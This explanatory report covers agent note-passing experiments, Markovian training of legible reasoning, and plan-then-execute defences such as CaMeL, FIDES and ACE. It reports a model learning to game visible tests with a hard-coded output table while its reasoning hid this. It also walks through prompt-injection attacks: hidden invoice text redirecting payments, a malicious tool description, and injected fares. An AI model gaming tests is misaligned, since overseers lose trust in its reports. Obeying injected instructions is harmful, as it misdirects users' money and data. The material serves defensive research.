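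In one version, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the relay version, eight agents played one life each and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. All six models did worse in the relay. For four of them, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent had after four lives, and the other two were further behind. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached the goal in 57% of the later relay lives, compared with 74% when it kept its history.

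Liu used two further arrangements to find out where the loss came from. Let M be the average score of the agent with its full history and R the score of the relay. F is the score when each new agent receives the complete record of earlier lives. C is the score when each new agent receives only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note can read the complete record. Then

**M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)**

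On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the total loss was 2.59 points. Changing the agent accounted for almost none of it (−0.05). Compressing the record into 300 characters accounted for 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note for 1.82. Liu's explanation is that a rule that takes several lives to work out begins as scattered observations. A writer who doesn't yet know that these observations matter leaves them out, so the next agent can't combine them with its own.

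The length limit was not the main obstacle. When agents received a 300-character note from the worlds' designer, who knew the rules, every model averaged at least 4.6 out of 5. This is good news for separating a planner from an executor, because an agent can do very well with a short text whose author has already solved the problem. The wording still mattered, since several of the designer's notes stated every rule but failed until someone reworded them.

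Coding agents also have the relay players' difficulty catching up on earlier work. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through software repairs and had other agents take over. When the successor was the same Qwen model and received only the half-changed code, it needed a median of 99 actions and tool results to finish, because it had to rediscover what its predecessor had tried. A written summary cut the median to 53, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 46.4% to 51.4%, which could be chance. With a full log of the earlier work, the share was 52.5%, but the opening prompt was about nine times as long as with a summary, and some successors wasted effort separating dead ends from useful evidence.

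Organized notes also help agents. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave models either the most recent part of a transcript or an equally long, organized record of facts, decisions and remaining work. Five of the six models had higher average scores on continuing the work when they received the organized record. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of tasks with the record and 44.7% with the partial transcript, though 57.9% with the full history. In one of the repairs that KC and Budathoki examined, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes identified the bug, the relevant test and what was still uncertain about the partial fix.

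Mistakes in notes persist, much as the relay's bug did. False statements about the rules were rare in Liu's chains, but when a note contained one, GPT-6.1 Sol repeated it in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. KC and Budathoki told successors to treat notes as evidence to verify, yet some still followed a predecessor's wrong interpretation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

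Instructions can also weaken as they pass from one agent to the next. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines how summaries can turn an order to stop into a caveat, and how delegation can turn a named person's duty into an optional check. In the invoice example, "otherwise stop and ask the bookkeeper" might become "take care with large amounts".

Better note-taking habits seemed to help Ought's players but did little for Liu's agents. When GPT-6.1 Sol was asked to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open, it scored 1.57, against 1.65 with an ordinary note. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, and letting the writer of a 300-character note read the complete record raised it to 3.47. The second change keeps the text bottleneck, since the next player still receives only the short note. But it lets the writer build up an understanding of the whole task that never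 appears in the note, which Ought had tried to prevent.

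## Can a model be trained to answer from its written reasoning alone?

Ought's volunteers and Liu's agents wrote notes with the skill they already had. Developers can also train a model to write text that contains enough to work from. Viteri and colleagues at Stanford proposed a way to do this in 2024 and published a heavily revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They call the resulting models Markovian, the mathematical term for a process whose next step depends only on its current state. Here the state is the model's written reasoning, which is the only input it has when it predicts the answer.

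### The update function and the answer policy

The method treats the model as two functions. The state-update function, u, reads the latest observation, x, and the current state, s, and writes a new state. The answer policy, π, reads only the state and gives probabilities for the next observation. In symbols, where ~ means "is drawn from",

**sₜ₊₁ ~ u(· | xₜ, sₜ)**

**xₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | sₜ₊₁)**

Question answering has only two observations, the question q and the answer a. The starting state is a fixed prompt telling the model to work through the problem step by step in a set number of tokens. The function u produces the reasoning c from this prompt and q, and the function π then predicts a from c. One language model computes both functions, but its context contains the question only while it writes the reasoning. If two questions produced the same reasoning, π would give the same answer probabilities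 for both, as the independence condition requires.

An untrained model does badly under this rule because it writes as if its reader could still see the question. In one problem from the training data, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B set up the equation 10x = 120 and then ran out of tokens. After training, the model divided 120 by 10 to get 12, subtracted 12 from 120, and wrote that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. A reader who hasn't seen the question can get the answer only from the trained model's text.

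### Reward, training loop and penalty

The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

**R = ln π(a | c) − ln π′(a | c′)**

Here a is the correct answer, c′ is the reasoning that the frozen copy writes for the same question, and π′ is the frozen copy's answer policy. Suppose the trained model gives "108" a probability of 80% after reading its own reasoning, and the frozen copy gives it 5% after reading the unfinished equation. The reward is ln 0.80 − ln 0.05, or about 2.8. Subtracting the frozen copy's score adjusts for difficulty, so the trained model gets little reward for a question the original model could already answer. The training data must include correct answers but doesn't need to include correct reasoning.

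Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, up to a fixed length. It does this many times in parallel.
2. The frozen copy writes its own reasoning for comparison.
3. With the question removed, each model scores the correct answer using only the text it wrote.
4. The training program rescales the rewards within the batch so that their average is zero and their standard deviation is one. A text therefore counts as good only if it beats the others in its batch.
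5. The program adjusts the model's weights to raise the reward, minus a penalty for unusual text.

Because the same weights write the text and read it, changing them affects the reward in two ways:

**∇E[R] = E[R ∇ln u(c | q) + ∇R]**

The term R ∇ln u makes the model more likely to write texts that earned a high reward. The term ∇R makes it better at getting the answer from a text it has written. In the 2024 version, a frozen copy of the original model read the texts, and training changed only the model that wrote them. When Viteri and colleagues removed ∇R from the revised version, average accuracy on five tests fell from 66.6% to 62.0%.

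The penalty is there because a model that must fit a problem into 100 tokens might invent a shorthand that nobody else can read. It is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained writer and the frozen one, which is the average of

**ln u(c | q) − ln u′(c | q)**

over the texts that the trained model writes. A text that the original model would almost never have produced has a very low u′ and is therefore expensive. Viteri and colleagues argue that this discourages private codes. However, the penalty has a weight of only 0.1, so a code that improved the answers enough would still be worth its price, and it does nothing to change how the model reads.

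### What it costs to remove the question

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second version of Llama 3.1 8B in the same way but let it see the question when it answered. They used four standard tests and one of their own. GSM8K and SVAMP contain math word problems, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. Their own test was to add fifteen numbers between 1 and 99.

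| Test | Token limit for reasoning | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 100 | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | +1.3 |
| Arithmetic | 150 | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| SVAMP | 50 | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 150 | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | −13.2 |
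| Average | | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% | −3.6 |

Viteri and colleagues report that removing the question lowers scores by 3 to 4 points on average, but most of that comes from a 13-point loss on MMLU. The average loss on the other four tests is only 1.2 points. The loss on GSM8K is moderate, and the differences on ARC-Challenge, arithmetic and SVAMP are within the margins of error.

The paper doesn't explain the MMLU result. Deleting a multiple-choice question also deletes its answer options, so the reasoning has to restate them or name the right one. This may be the reason, but ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, and the model lost nothing there with a third of the tokens. MMLU questions may contain more details that matter to the answer. Raising the token limit could test this.

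Some of the loss may come from the training recipe. A variant labelled "Unnorm" in the paper reached 62.8% on MMLU, which would reduce the loss to 5.9 points. On GSM8K, two other variants scored 61.6% and 62.2%, close to the 63.3% of the model that could see the question. Picking the best variant for each test after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is, especially as the paper reports only one version of the comparison model. Still, a well-tuned model would probably lose less than the table shows.

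A test on Wikipedia articles also suggests that the training recipe matters. The model read 200 tokens of an article, wrote 50 tokens of its own, and then predicted the next 100 tokens of the article. The average log-probability of the correct continuation was −2.56 when the original 200 tokens were removed before the prediction. It was worse, at −2.90, for a comparison model that could still see them. Extra information can't make prediction harder in principle, so the comparison model must have trained less successfully.

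The low scores before training make the gains look bigger than they are. On MMLU the original model scored 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.2% on ARC-Challenge for the same Llama model without further training, when it had worked examples and could see the question. So most of the rise from 36.1% to 79.9% probably came from the model learning to put what it already knew into 50 usable tokens.

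Results also vary by model. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from Alibaba, improved from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the addition problems, which Llama had almost mastered.

### Corrupting the reasoning

To check that the answers really depend on the text, Viteri and colleagues damaged it. They deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits at random, or cut text from the beginning or end. If c̃ is the damaged text, the effect on a Markovian model is

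**ln π(a | c) − ln π(a | c̃)**

They subtracted the corresponding drop for the model that could see the question. On the Wikipedia task, with 1,024 examples for each kind and amount of damage, the Markovian model's drop was larger by an average of 0.24 when the damage affected 20% of the text and 0.98 when it affected all of it. An extra drop of 0.69 would halve the probability.

Damaging the written reasoning reduced the Markovian model's accuracy by 25.0 points more than the comparison model's on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On arithmetic, it reduced the Markovian model's accuracy by 1.5 points less. Both models solved about 98% of the addition problems with intact text, and roughly half as many when a fifth of the characters were changed. The comparison model was evidently relying on its written sums even though it could see the question. This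 fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to write down work that is too long for its layers.

Some of these results follow from the design. When all the reasoning text is removed, a Markovian model has nothing to answer from, while the comparison model can still read the question. The results with light damage are better evidence, because both models still have most of their text. They show that the answers depend on the written reasoning, but reasoning written in a code that no person could read would pass the same test.

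### How much of the reasoning has to be written

In the 2024 experiments, which used Mistral 7B on addition problems, cutting just the last 10% of the text began to hurt performance early in training. Viteri and colleagues suggest that the reader relied especially on the end, where the answer or the step just before it tends to appear. In the revised version, the trained Llama model wrote the correct sum somewhere in its text more than 99% of the time. One text goes through fourteen running totals, from 1 + 47 = 48 to 683 + 78 = 761, and then gives the answer as 761, so a reader only has to copy the last number to answer correctly.

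Removing the question forces the model to write "761", but not the thirteen totals before it. The model writes those because it can't add fifteen numbers reliably without them. On an easier question, it might work out the answer while reading, write one sentence stating it, and still earn the full reward. It might also add an explanation unrelated to how it found the answer. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and think the length limit and the penalty make it unlikely, but they claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

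Markovian training makes the written reasoning causally responsible for the answer, as Stuhlmüller wanted from an authentic reasoner, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning is complete. This is a serious gap for oversight, because a planner trained this way would earn its reward for writing "Pay £1,840 to account 5521" whether or not it also wrote down its reason.

### Can other models use the text?

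If the trained model had developed a private language, its reasoning should help only copies of itself. Viteri and colleagues took the reasoning Llama wrote for GSM8K problems at successive points in its training and gave it to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. As Llama's training went on, all three models gave higher probabilities to the correct answers, and their gains roughly tracked Llama's. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated hidden message, so the text must contain reasoning in natural language.

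The test shows that the useful part of the text is readable, but it is weaker evidence about the reasoning. A text that ends by saying the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more will help GPT-2 even if GPT-2 can't follow the division. The improvement also doesn't rule out extra information in the text that only Llama can use. Detecting that would require comparing how much Llama gains from its own text with how much an equally capable, unrelated model gains from it.

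The Wikipedia task is a better test because there is no short answer to copy. On this task, Llama's predictions improved when it read texts that Mistral wrote later in its training. Training also made the texts more useful. Given the opening of an article on apoptosis, a form of cell death, the original Llama model commented on the formal style, while the trained one summarized what the passage said about cells. Neither test involved human readers, and Viteri and colleagues leave that to future work.

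### One set of weights on both sides

The revised method trains the writer and the reader together on the same weights, so they can develop new conventions beyond the habits they already share. The 2024 version was safer in this respect because its reader was frozen and could not learn a new code, so the writer had to adapt to it. Freezing the reader may reduce accuracy, but no experiment compares a frozen reader with a trained one on the same model.

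In an appendix, Viteri and colleagues consider using a person as the reader. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and is rewarded for writing messages that help a person predict what the security camera will show next. This would reward legibility directly, even where the AI predicts better than any human expert, but people would have to read a great many training texts. It would also reward correct predictions of the camera's picture even if a thief had tampered with the camera to show a diamond that was gone.

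### Later attempts

Later work has mostly weakened the separation to make training more practical. In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues leave the question in the context but stop the answer from using it through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. The answer can still draw on the activations for each word of the reasoning. The model computed these while the question was visible, so they can carry details of the question that the words don't mention. If the invoice agent worked this way, the criminal's account number could reach the payment through the activations for a harmless word such as "therefore". Deleting the question and recomputing the activations from the written reasoning alone prevents this.

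Wang and colleagues also tried deletion, which gave 85.6% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, against 86.8% with blocked attention. That difference is too small to mean much on 500 questions. They prefer blocking, partly because it did better on most of their measures of whether the answer depends on the reasoning. Oddly, with deletion, replacing the question while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the answer 20.2% of the time on an easier set of science questions, although a model that can't see the question should be almost unaffected. On true/false questions, hiding the whole question sometimes left nothing to identify the statement being judged, so Wang and colleagues hid only 80% of the words.

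*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) limits the question's role only during training. In one version, the answer cannot attend to the question while the program calculates weight updates. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to those updates. The trained model can attend to everything as usual, so nothing enforces any reliance on written reasoning that it learned in training.

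Their most relevant experiment is on code repair, with models of 4 and 12 billion parameters from Google's Gemma 3 family. The model was rewarded for passing visible tests, which it could do by fixing the bug or by writing a table of the expected outputs. Under every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to cheat, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning almost never revealed the table. After training with CoT Gradient, it often did, so a monitor could have caught the cheating. The larger model showed similar trends.

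Jia and colleagues also used CoT Gradient to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and it lost no accuracy compared with ordinary training. When they later added wrong hints to the questions, it followed them about as often as the ordinarily trained model did, but its reasoning was more likely to show the hint. They could not run the attention-blocking versions at this scale, because the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

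*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) provides some evidence from larger models, although its purpose is to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. Its method, Delethink, splits the reasoning into chunks and carries only a limited amount of text from one chunk to the next. Existing models of up to 120 billion parameters could often work this way without special training, and chunks of about 16,000 tokens gave almost the same performance as an unbroken context. With 8,000-token chunks, models needed further training to pass on what mattered. A puzzle that required tracking a whole grid was harder still, because the grid could be too large to fit in the carried text.

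None of these experiments trains an agent to take a series of actions. The reward in Markovian training needs a known correct answer, which is easy to supply for a sum. For the invoice agent, somebody would have to decide the right action in thousands of cases, including some where the agent should stop and ask instead of paying. An agent would also have to rewrite its text after each observation. The equations for u and π allow for this, but Viteri and colleagues tested only a single update. A series of updates would resemble Liu's relay, where most of the loss came from writing each note from the one before.

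## How does a plan-then-execute agent work?

A plan-then-execute agent writes its whole plan once, before it observes anything, so it avoids the information loss that can occur when notes are rewritten after every observation. Developers can build one from ordinary language models, without the special training that Viteri and colleagues used, because the surrounding software keeps the planner and executor separate.

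### Paying the invoice

Take the bookkeeper's request again: "Read the invoice that Northgate Paper emailed today and pay it." The planner receives this request, a list of tools, and the firm's standing instructions, which say that a person must approve any payment of £2,000 or more. It does not receive the email or the invoice. It writes a short program:

```
email   = find_email(sender="Northgate Paper", date="today")
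invoice = open_attachment(email)
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due, in pounds?", invoice, answer=number)
account = saved_account("Northgate Paper")

if amount < 2000:
    pay(account, amount)
else:
    ask_user("This invoice is for £2,000 or more. Should I pay it?")
```

The names to the left of the equals signs are variables, which are still empty when the planner finishes. The executor is an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan line by line and fills them in:

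1. It searches the mailbox and stores Northgate's email in `email`.
2. It opens the attachment and stores the text in `invoice`.
3. It sends the question and the invoice to the reader, a second language model that has no tools. The reader answers 1840. The interpreter checks that this is a number and stores it in `amount`.
4. It looks up the account that the firm has on file for Northgate.
5. It finds that 1840 is less than 2000 and calls the bank.

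The planner had finished before the first of these steps, and it never learns what the invoice said.

Because the planner writes code to handle outputs it hasn't seen, it needs a description of their format in advance. If `open_attachment` returned a list of pages instead of a single text, the third line might fail, whereas an ordinary agent would read the list and adjust. The tool descriptions in two standard agent benchmarks did not specify these formats, so the experiments in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* required fuller descriptions of every tool, which have to be written only once for each set of tools.

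### When the invoice contains an instruction

Suppose the invoice contains the criminal's white text, this time with an instruction to pay account 5521. The text goes into `invoice`, which only the reader processes. The reader may well follow the instruction, but it can't call the bank, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. No line of the program takes an account from the invoice, so the money goes to Northgate's saved account. If the instruction were to send the firm's customer list instead, the agent wouldn't send it, because the program never sends an email.

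The white text can still change the total that the reader reports. If the reader reports £1,990, the firm overpays Northgate by £150, which helps the criminal only if they work for Northgate. If it reports £5,000, the bookkeeper gets an unnecessary question. Outside data can affect which of the planner's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

This protection depends on the planner having written a sensible program. Suppose the fourth line had been:

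```
account = ask_reader("Which account should we pay?", invoice, answer=account_number)
```

The program would still make one payment, at the same point and under the same condition. But the reader could now return 5521, in which case the interpreter would pay the criminal.

### Keeping track of where values came from

The earliest of these designs had the same weakness. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed the design in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It pairs a privileged model that can use tools with a quarantined model that can't. An ordinary program called the controller passes messages between them.

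Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize $VAR1. The controller inserts the real text, stores the summary as $VAR2, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes "Your latest email, summarized: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the output is a choice from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that it is on the list and then show it to the privileged model.

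Willison's design isn't strictly a plan-then-execute agent, because the privileged model chooses its actions one at a time. But it protects the choice of actions in much the same way, since the privileged model receives little more than variable names between actions. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would remove the protection.

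Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a flaw he had missed. Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, but it has to use whatever address the quarantined model finds there, so anyone who can edit the notes can redirect the document, just as the white text could redirect the payment in the second version of the invoice program.

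CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", was DeepMind's answer. Its planner writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, much like the invoice program. As the interpreter runs the program, it tags every value with its source and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so if `invoice` came from an email, `amount` did too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tags to determine whether the call is allowed. In Willison's example, the agent may always read email. It may send email to an address already trusted under the user's policies, but it has to ask the user about an unknown one.

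CaMeL's policy for payments in the AgentDojo benchmark was roughly that the recipient must come from the user. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that this rule is both too strict and too lenient. It would stop a payment to account 5521, but also a legitimate payment if the supplier's account number appeared only on the invoice. It also doesn't protect the amount. If a user says "Pay Joe back for the flowers", the agent may look up the price on the web, where an injected instruction could increase the amount paid. To run the invoice program safely, the firm would need its own policy, which might accept accounts from its supplier records and compare the amount with the original order.

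CaMeL's separation also improves privacy. Reading an invoice is easier than writing a plan, so a small model on the firm's own computer can do the reading. The company that hosts the planner then never receives the firm's emails.

### Planning one action at a time

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the hidden variables and the tags but doesn't write the plan in advance. Its planner chooses one action, waits for the result, and then chooses the next (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). This lets it react to what happens, as long as it doesn't read anything that could hijack it.

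FIDES labels all data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A combination of data is trusted only if every part of it is:

**T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U**

The planner's context starts out trusted, because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions. When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks whether reading it would change the context's label from trusted to untrusted. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the planner sees the result. FIDES checks each field separately, so a planner might see the date of an email but not the subject or the body.

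A second label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. A policy can then block any message to someone who isn't on the list.

FIDES could pay the invoice like this:

1. The planner searches for the email and opens the attachment. FIDES stores the text in a variable.
2. The planner has a reader model extract the total. FIDES stores the answer, 1840, in a second variable.
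3. The planner needs to know whether the total is below £2,000, but it can't see the number. It asks the reader exactly that, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
4. The planner uses a tool called `inspect` to look at the answer, which is "yes".
5. The planner pays the saved account the amount in the second variable.

The fourth step brings untrusted data into the planner's context. FIDES can allow this because its labels also record how much information a value can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no limit. A policy can let the planner make a payment after it receives a "yes", which is very unlikely to work as an instruction. If the planner read the whole invoice, its context would become untrusted and the policy would block the payment. CaMeL doesn't need this allowance, because its interpreter compares the amount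 with £2,000 and the planner never receives the result.

Costa and colleagues tested a version of FIDES without the restricted answers, which most of the test tasks didn't need. One test shows what can go wrong when a planner sees only part of the data. The user had asked for a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates of recent transactions, but their subject lines were stored in variables. It guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject lines. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

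### When the tools themselves are untrusted

CaMeL and FIDES give their planners a description of every tool and assume the descriptions are honest. An attacker who wrote one of the tools could put an instruction in its description. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues), a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, demonstrated this attack on an earlier system called IsolateGPT. A user wanted to know a taxi fare and had two apps installed, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out of any plan for calculating fares. The planner left MetroHail out, and the user saw only QuickRide's price.

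Li and colleagues call their own system Abstract-Concrete-Execute, or ACE. Its planner works from the user's request and, if the developer supplies one, a trusted description of the setting. The planner has no information about which apps the user has installed.

In the abstract phase, the planner invents apps for the task. It gives each one a name, a description, and a type for every input and output, then writes a program that uses the apps. For the invoice, it might invent an EmailFinder, an InvoiceTotalReader, a SupplierAccountLookup and a PaymentSender.

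In the concrete phase, ACE looks for installed apps that can do these jobs. It first makes a shortlist of apps with similar descriptions. Another language model then decides, for one pair of apps at a time, whether the installed app can do the invented app's job. QuickRide's description can't affect the decision about MetroHail, because the model makes each decision separately.

ACE then checks the plan before running any of it. Each app has a clearance for certain kinds of information, and the user says how sensitive the request is. A program traces where every value in the plan could end up. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal information, so ACE rejects it. The check can also find leaks that a reader might miss, such as a loop that sends the contents of a variable over the network and then loads bank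 details into that variable. The first pass sends an empty text, but the second sends the bank details. ACE's planning language allows only simple loops, which makes the analysis easier.

In the execution phase, a program called the orchestrator starts each app in its own container, a sealed-off environment with only the permissions the app needs. The orchestrator also passes values between the apps and checks their types. In another of the taxi attacks, QuickRide returned a sentence with an instruction to report an inflated fare for MetroHail. IsolateGPT repeated the inflated fare to the user. ACE's plan expected a number from QuickRide, so the user saw MetroHail's real fare and "TypeError" in place of QuickRide's.

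ACE does not check whether an app returns correct results, so a malicious InvoiceTotalReader could return the wrong number and still pass every type check. In one set of 2,000 trials, ACE ran an attacker's app three times because it suited the user's task. Li and colleagues did not count these runs as security failures.

### What each part can see

| Design | Planner | Executor | Data reader |
|---|---|---|---|
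| Dual-model pattern | The request, the tools, variable names, notices that a step has finished, and answers from a fixed list | The controller handles each action and the contents of every variable | The planner's question and the untrusted text; it has no tools |
| CaMeL | The request and the tool descriptions, but no tool outputs | The interpreter has the whole program, every value, and the tags on each value | The planner's question and the data that the program passes to it; it has no tools |
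| FIDES | The request, the tool descriptions, its own earlier actions, trusted outputs, variable names, and anything it inspects | The software that runs each action has that action, every stored value and all the labels | The planner's question and the variables it selects; it has no tools |
| ACE | The request and an optional trusted description of the setting, but no installed apps or outputs | The orchestrator has the checked plan and the values that pass between apps | ACE has no separate reader; each app gets only the inputs that the plan gives it |

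### Where a person can check the plan

CaMeL and ACE produce a complete program before taking any action, so a person can read it and decide whether to let it run. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) count this among the main benefits of planning in advance. FIDES never has a complete plan, so a person could only approve its actions one at a time, without knowing which would follow.

The bookkeeper can catch different mistakes when approving the program than when approving the payment. Before the program runs, they could notice that it takes the account number from the invoice, but not that white text had raised the total, because `amount` is still empty. A request for approval just before the payment would show the account and the amount, and the bookkeeper could compare the amount with the order. Xiang and colleagues recommend allowing for a human decision at both points. In their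 proposed architecture, a language model usually reviews the plan and refers unclear cases to a person.

People get tired of approving an agent's actions. Willison warned in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and CaMeL's developers accept that this is still a problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests matching the level of approval to the risk. An agent could read a calendar without asking, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file if the request used untrusted data, and require stronger approval for a bank transfer. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking more questions at the start of a task so that the agent interrupts less later. For instance, if a user wants a summary of "urgent" emails, even a perfect model would have to ask what counts as urgent.

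The plan also has to be short enough to read. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo tasks averaged 52 lines, with about five tool calls and four branches. A programmer could check one in a few minutes, though a bookkeeper might struggle. When they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the programs averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that go unused in any given run. Each line is also harder to judge. The line `pay(account, amount)` can only be a payment, but a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

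### When a step fails

The program has a branch for each problem the planner foresaw. Foerster and colleagues instructed their planner to write such branches throughout. Its programs have a reader model describe the screen, then check the description against what the planner expected (for example, that a cookie banner is visible) before clicking. If the check fails, the program tries another route, and if no routes are left, the task fails.

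The invoice program has no branch for an email without an attachment. If such an email arrived, `open_attachment` would fail, the program would stop, and Northgate would not get its money until somebody found out why. A more careful planner might have added a line that looks for the total in the body of the email.

But no planner can anticipate everything. Xiang and colleagues imagine an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. The plan uses a web address that the service has retired, so the server returns a "410 Gone" error. The new address is in the service's documentation, but the plan has no step for checking it, so the agent may repeat the failed request and never finish. Fixing a bug is even harder to plan in advance, because each test result determines what to try next.

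FIDES handles unexpected results better because its planner chooses the next action after every step. If a policy blocks an action, FIDES notifies the planner, which can try something else. But an explanation of a failure that comes from an untrusted source would go into a variable like any other untrusted output, so the planner might receive notice of the failure without the reason. Unnecessary steps can also limit what the planner can do. In one test, it requested a list of chat channels although the user had already named the right one, and the list made its context untrusted, which restricted its later actions.

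If no combination of installed apps passes ACE's checks, ACE reports an error without running any of them. During execution, the orchestrator shuts down any app that takes too long and reports the failure to the process running the plan.

For some tasks, the plan is in the untrusted data. Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "Do whatever Northgate's email asks." A planner that can't read the email can't write the steps. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of this kind of separation. A FIDES planner could inspect the email, but a policy would then block any payment. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions.

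As a partial solution, Costa and colleagues have the reader choose from a list. For the Northgate email, the planner might allow three responses: pay the invoice, ask for a corrected one, or forward the email to the bookkeeper. An injected instruction could make the reader choose the wrong response, but it couldn't add a fourth.

Another option is to let the planner revise its plan partway through. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) lists re-planning among the advanced additions to the basic pattern. Xiang and colleagues think that general-purpose agents will often need it, although it gives outside data a way to influence the plan. They suggest that the planner submit each change as a short, structured record, such as "replace the retired address with this one". A second model would judge the record without seeing the web page or error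 message that prompted it. A simple rule couldn't tell whether the new address was relevant to the task or a risky new source of data, but a model might. Xiang and colleagues concede that relying on the model's judgment means giving up a complete guarantee.

They also suggest having a model write a strict check for each piece of data before it arrives. For the invoice, the check might accept a total only if it is a number in the table cell beside the words "Total due". White text elsewhere on the page could no longer change the amount, though a false figure in the table still could.

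## What can be proved about an agent whose plan is fixed in advance?

A plan-then-execute agent blocks some attacks no matter how badly its language models behave, so researchers can prove security properties of it. The proofs assume that the planner and the user's request can be trusted. They don't assume this of anything the agent later reads from outside.

### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity is the guarantee that only actions written in the plan can run, in the order and under the conditions it sets. It follows from what the planner and the interpreter receive. Let r be everything the planner receives, and u everything the agent later reads from outside, such as the invoice. The planner writes the plan, P, from r alone, so changing u can't change P. The interpreter runs only the calls in P. Therefore

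**for every u, the run follows one of the paths through P**

The invoice program has two paths, one ending in a payment and the other in a question to the bookkeeper. A run may stop early with an error, but it can't take a third path, even if the reader model follows every instruction in the text it reads. Training a model to ignore injected text can't give the same assurance, because a new attack may still get through.

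The argument fails if outside content can get back to the planner. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) therefore calls the planner only once per request. If a safety check rejects the plan, the agent reports a failure and doesn't ask for another plan, because a planner that kept revising an unsafe plan in response to the checker might eventually get it accepted.

The guarantee is weaker when the plan allows more possible runs. A program with n independent yes/no branches has 2ⁿ paths, so the long programs that Foerster and colleagues generated for operating a computer can allow a great many runs.

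### Corrupted values and steered branches

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Data-flow security means that untrusted content can't manipulate the values a plan uses, either as inputs to an action or to choose between branches. Separating the planner from outside content provides only control-flow integrity.

An attacker can do harm by corrupting a value, without injecting an instruction. Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The agent takes the right steps on both days, but the account number on the invoice belongs to the attacker. Training the model to ignore instructions in documents would not help, because a false account number is not an instruction.

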